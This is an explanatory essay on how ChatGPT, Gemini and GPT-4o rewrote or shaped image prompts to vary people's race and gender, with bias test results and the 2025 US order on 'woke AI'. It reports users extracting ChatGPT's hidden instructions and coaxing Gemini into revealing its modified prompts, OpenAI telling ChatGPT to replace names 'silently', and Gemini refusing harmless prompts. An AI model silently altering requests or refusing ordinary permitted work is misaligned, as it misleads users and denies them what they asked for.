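OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite requests for DALL-E 3 partly to improve quality, since a vague request produces a duller picture than a detailed one, and partly to reduce bias. In an early trial, the people in DALL-E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female, whereas DALL-E 2 had favoured men. The shift towards women may be partly because OpenAI had since loosened the broad filters that removed many pictures of women from the training data. In response to the trial, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more varied people.

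The method relies on DALL-E 3 following detailed prompts closely. But describing one person can change how another looks. OpenAI tested a prompt for a concert with a female violinist and a male guitarist that specified only the guitarist's ethnicity. When the prompt called him "Asian", the violinist tended to look Asian too, but "African" had no such effect on her. So it is safer to describe everyone in the scene.

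OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to give the "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person" in direct terms in its image prompts, and not to make everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. It could use "diverse" only for groups of more than three, and it was not to change memes or the origins of fictional characters. Dustin Miller, a user, extracted these instructions, and Willison independently got the same text, which makes it unlikely that ChatGPT had invented them.

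A language model that writes all four prompts together can avoid a problem with DALL-E 2's random words. If software picks "male" or "female" at random for each of four pictures, all four will show the same gender one time in eight.

In December 2023, Offert and Phan asked ChatGPT for a lawyer holding a sign, with an empty pair of quotation marks for the sign's text. ChatGPT rewrote the prompt to include a "young East Asian male lawyer" and "a blank white sign". The old trick of using a sign to reveal added words no longer worked, but the interface now displayed them.

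OpenAI did not disclose everything. Willison found that it had instructed ChatGPT not to list the prompts in its replies, although users could find them by clicking. He also found an instruction to replace references to real people "silently", and to write "religious figure" instead of "Pope". That rule was meant to hide a person's identity, but it could also remove the word that determined who should appear, leaving ChatGPT to choose a descent for an unspecified religious figure.

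### What the rewriting got wrong

OpenAI admitted that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases and go against what the user wanted. Early versions often added too much. One rewritten prompt described a palace of golden potatoes ruled by tiny potato kings, and included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. In other cases, ChatGPT gave human traits to nonhuman things.

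OpenAI compared two pictures of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, made from prompts that were identical except that one included the word "Japanese". Adding the word changed the man's ethnicity, as intended, but also the blurred scenery behind him.

OpenAI tested two ways to improve the rewriting: tuning the instructions it gave ChatGPT, and having a second language model rewrite ChatGPT's prompt. The scores below combine accuracy on several tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted. They are only meaningful relative to each other.

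| Second rewriting step | Untuned instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL-E 3 with tuned instructions and no second step, citing speed, performance and user experience. This gained 3.2 points, about a fifth of the 16.3-point gain that OpenAI had found possible. Even untuned instructions would have scored higher with a second step. As in 2022, OpenAI chose a quick correction, but this time its own figures showed how much better a slower one could work.

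By the spring of 2024, ChatGPT was not reliably adding descent and gender to image prompts. When Brookings tested DALL-E 3 in March and April, ChatGPT rewrote "a group of rich people" as "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but it rewrote "rich people" without mentioning diversity. Even when the prompt included "a group of", slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a range of skin tones.

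The results for "a successful person" were worse, with all 20 pictures showing someone who looked white, male and young. ChatGPT's rewritten prompts typically added stereotypical signs of success, such as a tailored suit and an office with a view of the skyline, but none mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, which left those to DALL-E 3. This seems to conflict with the instructions from October, so OpenAI may have changed them, or ChatGPT may not have been following them.

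### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024 and stopped it from drawing people about three weeks later. According to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), one widely shared post on X showed four pictures Gemini produced when asked for a Founding Father of America: a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, another darker-skinned man and an Asian man, all in colonial-era dress. The same post showed an Indian woman as pope. Other users got multiracial Nazi soldiers and medieval British kings, according to Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024).

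People shared the most startling pictures, so it is hard to know how common such pictures were. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked Gemini for pictures of an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other people, and got white people every time.

Google gave its explanation on 23 February, the day after the pause. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that someone who asks for football players probably wants to see a range of people, because Gemini has users all over the world. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, named two causes:

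- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.
- The model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

Google had temporarily stopped generating pictures of people until it could improve the feature and test it extensively. But according to Fortune (2024), Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended prompts.

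### Whether Gemini rewrote prompts

Raghavan did not explain in his post what the "tuning" was, and Google declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. The claim that Gemini added words to prompts comes from outsiders. According to Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, about two weeks earlier Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, had shared a way to make Gemini reveal its modified prompts, and found that they explicitly mentioned different ethnicities. Ars Technica concluded more cautiously that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary", partly because a user on X claimed to have made Gemini describe the process.

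Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, offered The Washington Post two possible explanations. Google might have been adding words to prompts, or it might have been generating, say, ten pictures and showing the four with the darkest skin. The second method can only select from pictures the model has already generated, so it would seldom produce four pictures of nonwhite Founding Fathers unless the model often generated them. Added words explain the viral post better, and they fit what Gostev found.

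Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* also attributes Gemini's refusals to draw white men to the rewriting. Google treats the refusals as a separate fault, which seems more plausible, because adding "South Asian" to a prompt would change the picture but wouldn't obviously make the chatbot refuse to draw one.

The table compares the three systems, using outside reports where Google gave no details.

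| | DALL-E 2, 2022 | DALL-E 3, 2023 | Gemini, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the change was triggered | The prompt described a person without race or gender | The prompt left people's traits open | Google did not give a rule, but wanted a range of people for open-ended prompts |
| Whether context counted | There is no sign that it did | ChatGPT read the whole prompt and had instructions to keep its intent | Google admitted that it had not allowed for cases where a range was wrong |
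| Whether users could see it | Only by accident, or through tricks such as the sign test | Yes, by clicking on the picture | Apparently only by coaxing Gemini into revealing it |

DALL-E 2's software may have had no information about history, but a modern language model can describe roughly what the Founding Fathers looked like. If Gemini's language model was rewriting the prompts, it had the information it needed to leave this one unchanged. Google had not made it use that information, and seems not to have tested enough historical prompts to notice. Ars Technica suggested that Google could simply instruct the system not to add diversity when a prompt has a historical subject.

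Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to do it properly in the time available. A historical exception still needs someone to decide what counts as historical. Vikings, for example, are a harder case than popes because, as The Washington Post pointed out, there is archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

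Google let Gemini generate images of people again in August 2024, at first for paying users, with a newer image model called Imagen 3. Google still offers developers a tool that uses a language model to rewrite Imagen prompts, as described in Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. The tool may only add visual detail, so it is not evidence that Google still adds ethnicities.

### From the prompt to the model

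In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default image generator, according to Enterprise AI World's *OpenAI Debuts Hyperrealistic Highly Accurate AI Image Generator for GPT 4o*. It was part of GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images. DALL-E 3 was a separate diffusion model that received a finished prompt, but GPT-4o generated the image itself, piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence.

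OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of underspecified prompts such as "a doctor". OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times and used software to classify the people in the pictures. These results are for prompts that asked for one person, except the last row, which comes from a separate test of historical and other well-specified prompts.

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
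| People classified as male | 86% | 79% |
| People classified as white | 90% | 67% |
| People classified as Black | 0% | 19% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Pictures that matched the expected traits | 92% | 97% |

In the DALL-E 3 column, 90% of the people were classified as white, even though OpenAI had set up the rewriting in 2023 to make people more varied. This fits what Brookings had found a year earlier and suggests that the rewriting was having little effect by then, at least on pictures of one person.

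GPT-4o was better on race but still drew mostly men, and the overall share hides part of the problem. OpenAI also measured how evenly the genders were split, using Shannon entropy:

H = −(p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

Here p and q are the shares of men and women. H is 0 if everyone is the same gender and 1 if the split is even. With 79% men and 21% women, H would be 0.74, but OpenAI reported only 0.27, probably because it calculated H for each prompt and then averaged the results. A 95 to 5 split would give about the same score. So a typical prompt produced nearly all men or nearly all women, and more than half of the prompts produced the same gender 20 times in a row. A model that always drew male doctors and female nurses would show this pattern, although OpenAI did not publish results for each job.

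The last row of the table covers the Gemini problem. OpenAI used prompts such as "The founding fathers", which call for people with particular traits rather than a diverse group, and checked whether the people shown had those traits. A generator that drew white men for everything would get the Founding Fathers right and doctors wrong, while one that diversified everything would do the reverse. GPT-4o improved on both kinds of prompt, which is better evidence of progress than a gain on either alone, but OpenAI designed and ran all of these tests itself.

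OpenAI planned to reduce the remaining bias by including more diverse examples in post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from its main dataset. Critics of DALL-E 2's added words had wanted this kind of change to the model itself. OpenAI had also moved away from weights based on the world's population. It wrote that there was no single correct balance, and that it eventually wanted images from underspecified prompts to reflect the user's location. A user in Lagos who asked for a teacher would then be more likely to get a Nigerian one.

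### Image generators in late 2026

OpenAI no longer offers DALL-E 2. It removed DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from the API on 12 May 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired. Notebookcheck reported that the last remaining DALL-E feature in ChatGPT, a dedicated version of the chatbot, was closing in August. Nobody can now run the sign test on DALL-E 2 through OpenAI or settle whether the insertion ever worked in the API.

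DALL-E 2's successors are far more widely used. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. DALL-E 2's users were making about 14 million a week in September 2022.

OpenAI has published less about who appears in these pictures than it did in 2025. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before making a picture. The software therefore makes even more of the decisions between the user's words and the result. But the card's tests are about prohibited content. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce violent, sexual or other forbidden images and measured how many its filters caught.

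OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) has the same emphasis. It reports that two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, let through a forbidden image for 1.09% and 1.41% of such prompts, respectively. Neither card gives the race or gender of the people drawn for a prompt like "a doctor", so readers can't tell from them whether the newer models kept, improved on or lost GPT-4o's gains.

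### The US order on "woke AI"

In his July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, President Trump criticized a major AI model for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name Gemini, but Gemini's pictures of the same three subjects had spread on X.

The order requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it), specifications or evaluations, and generally do not have to disclose its weights.

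In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. None of these has to include the prompt behind a particular picture.

The order defines a language model by its ability to answer in text, so a standalone image generator like DALL-E 2 would probably fall outside it. A chatbot that rewrites image prompts would be covered. If an agency regarded added race and gender words as an ideological judgment, the vendor could point out in its defence that DALL-E 3 displays them, which it could not do if the words were hidden.
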